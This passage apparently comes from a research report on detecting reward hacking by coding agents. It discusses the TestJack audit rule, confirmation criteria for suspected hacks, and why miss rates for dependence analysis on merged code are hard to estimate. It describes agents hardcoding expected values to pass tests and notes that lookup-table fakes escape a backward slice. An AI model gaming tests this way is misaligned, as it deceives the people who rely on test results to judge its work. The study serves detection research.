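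*TestJack* applies a similar rule. Every submission it audits has already passed the official tests, and a suspicion counts only when a new test fails on the submission, passes on the reference solution, and demonstrates the particular fault suspected. The last condition matters when literal matches are common. With forty expected prices in the tests, an honest change has a 78% chance of an accidental match, by the earlier estimate. If any failed test were enough to confirm a suspicion, about four in five honest bugs that passed the visible tests would count as hacks.

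Counting a finding as confirmed only if the code passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones misses some hacks. Only seven of the 14 hacks that Gabor and colleagues confirmed met both conditions, so even a perfect static check could confirm only half of them under this rule. The rule suits a study of how often hacks succeed, or a decision to penalise an agent. A reviewer who wants to see every attempt would also need to read the unconfirmed findings.

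### The miss rate on ordinary merged code

All these studies examined benchmark submissions, training runs, generated graders or invented transcripts, so none measured how many hardcoded substitutions a dependence analysis would miss in code that a team had reviewed and merged. Ferreira's trial of an unused-input analysis did cover two real projects, but nobody knew how many faults they contained.

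The overall miss rate depends on which fakes occur in practice:

$$\text{miss rate} = \sum_v (\text{share of fakes of type } v) \times (\text{miss rate on type } v).$$

The second factor is fairly easy to measure. Researchers could take working functions from real projects, replace them with fakes like the nine shipping variants, and count how many the analysis reports. A backward slice would report a bare constant but miss a lookup table, so the share of fakes it missed would depend on how common each kind is in real code. It would miss 20% if 80% were bare constants and 20% were lookup tables, and 80% if the proportions were reversed.

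To find the proportions, people would have to check a random sample of merged code by hand. If hardcoding were as common there as in the fair contest problems (4 in 435), they would have to read about 11,000 functions to find 100 examples. They couldn't save time by reading only the functions that a tool had reported, because they wouldn't see the cases it missed.
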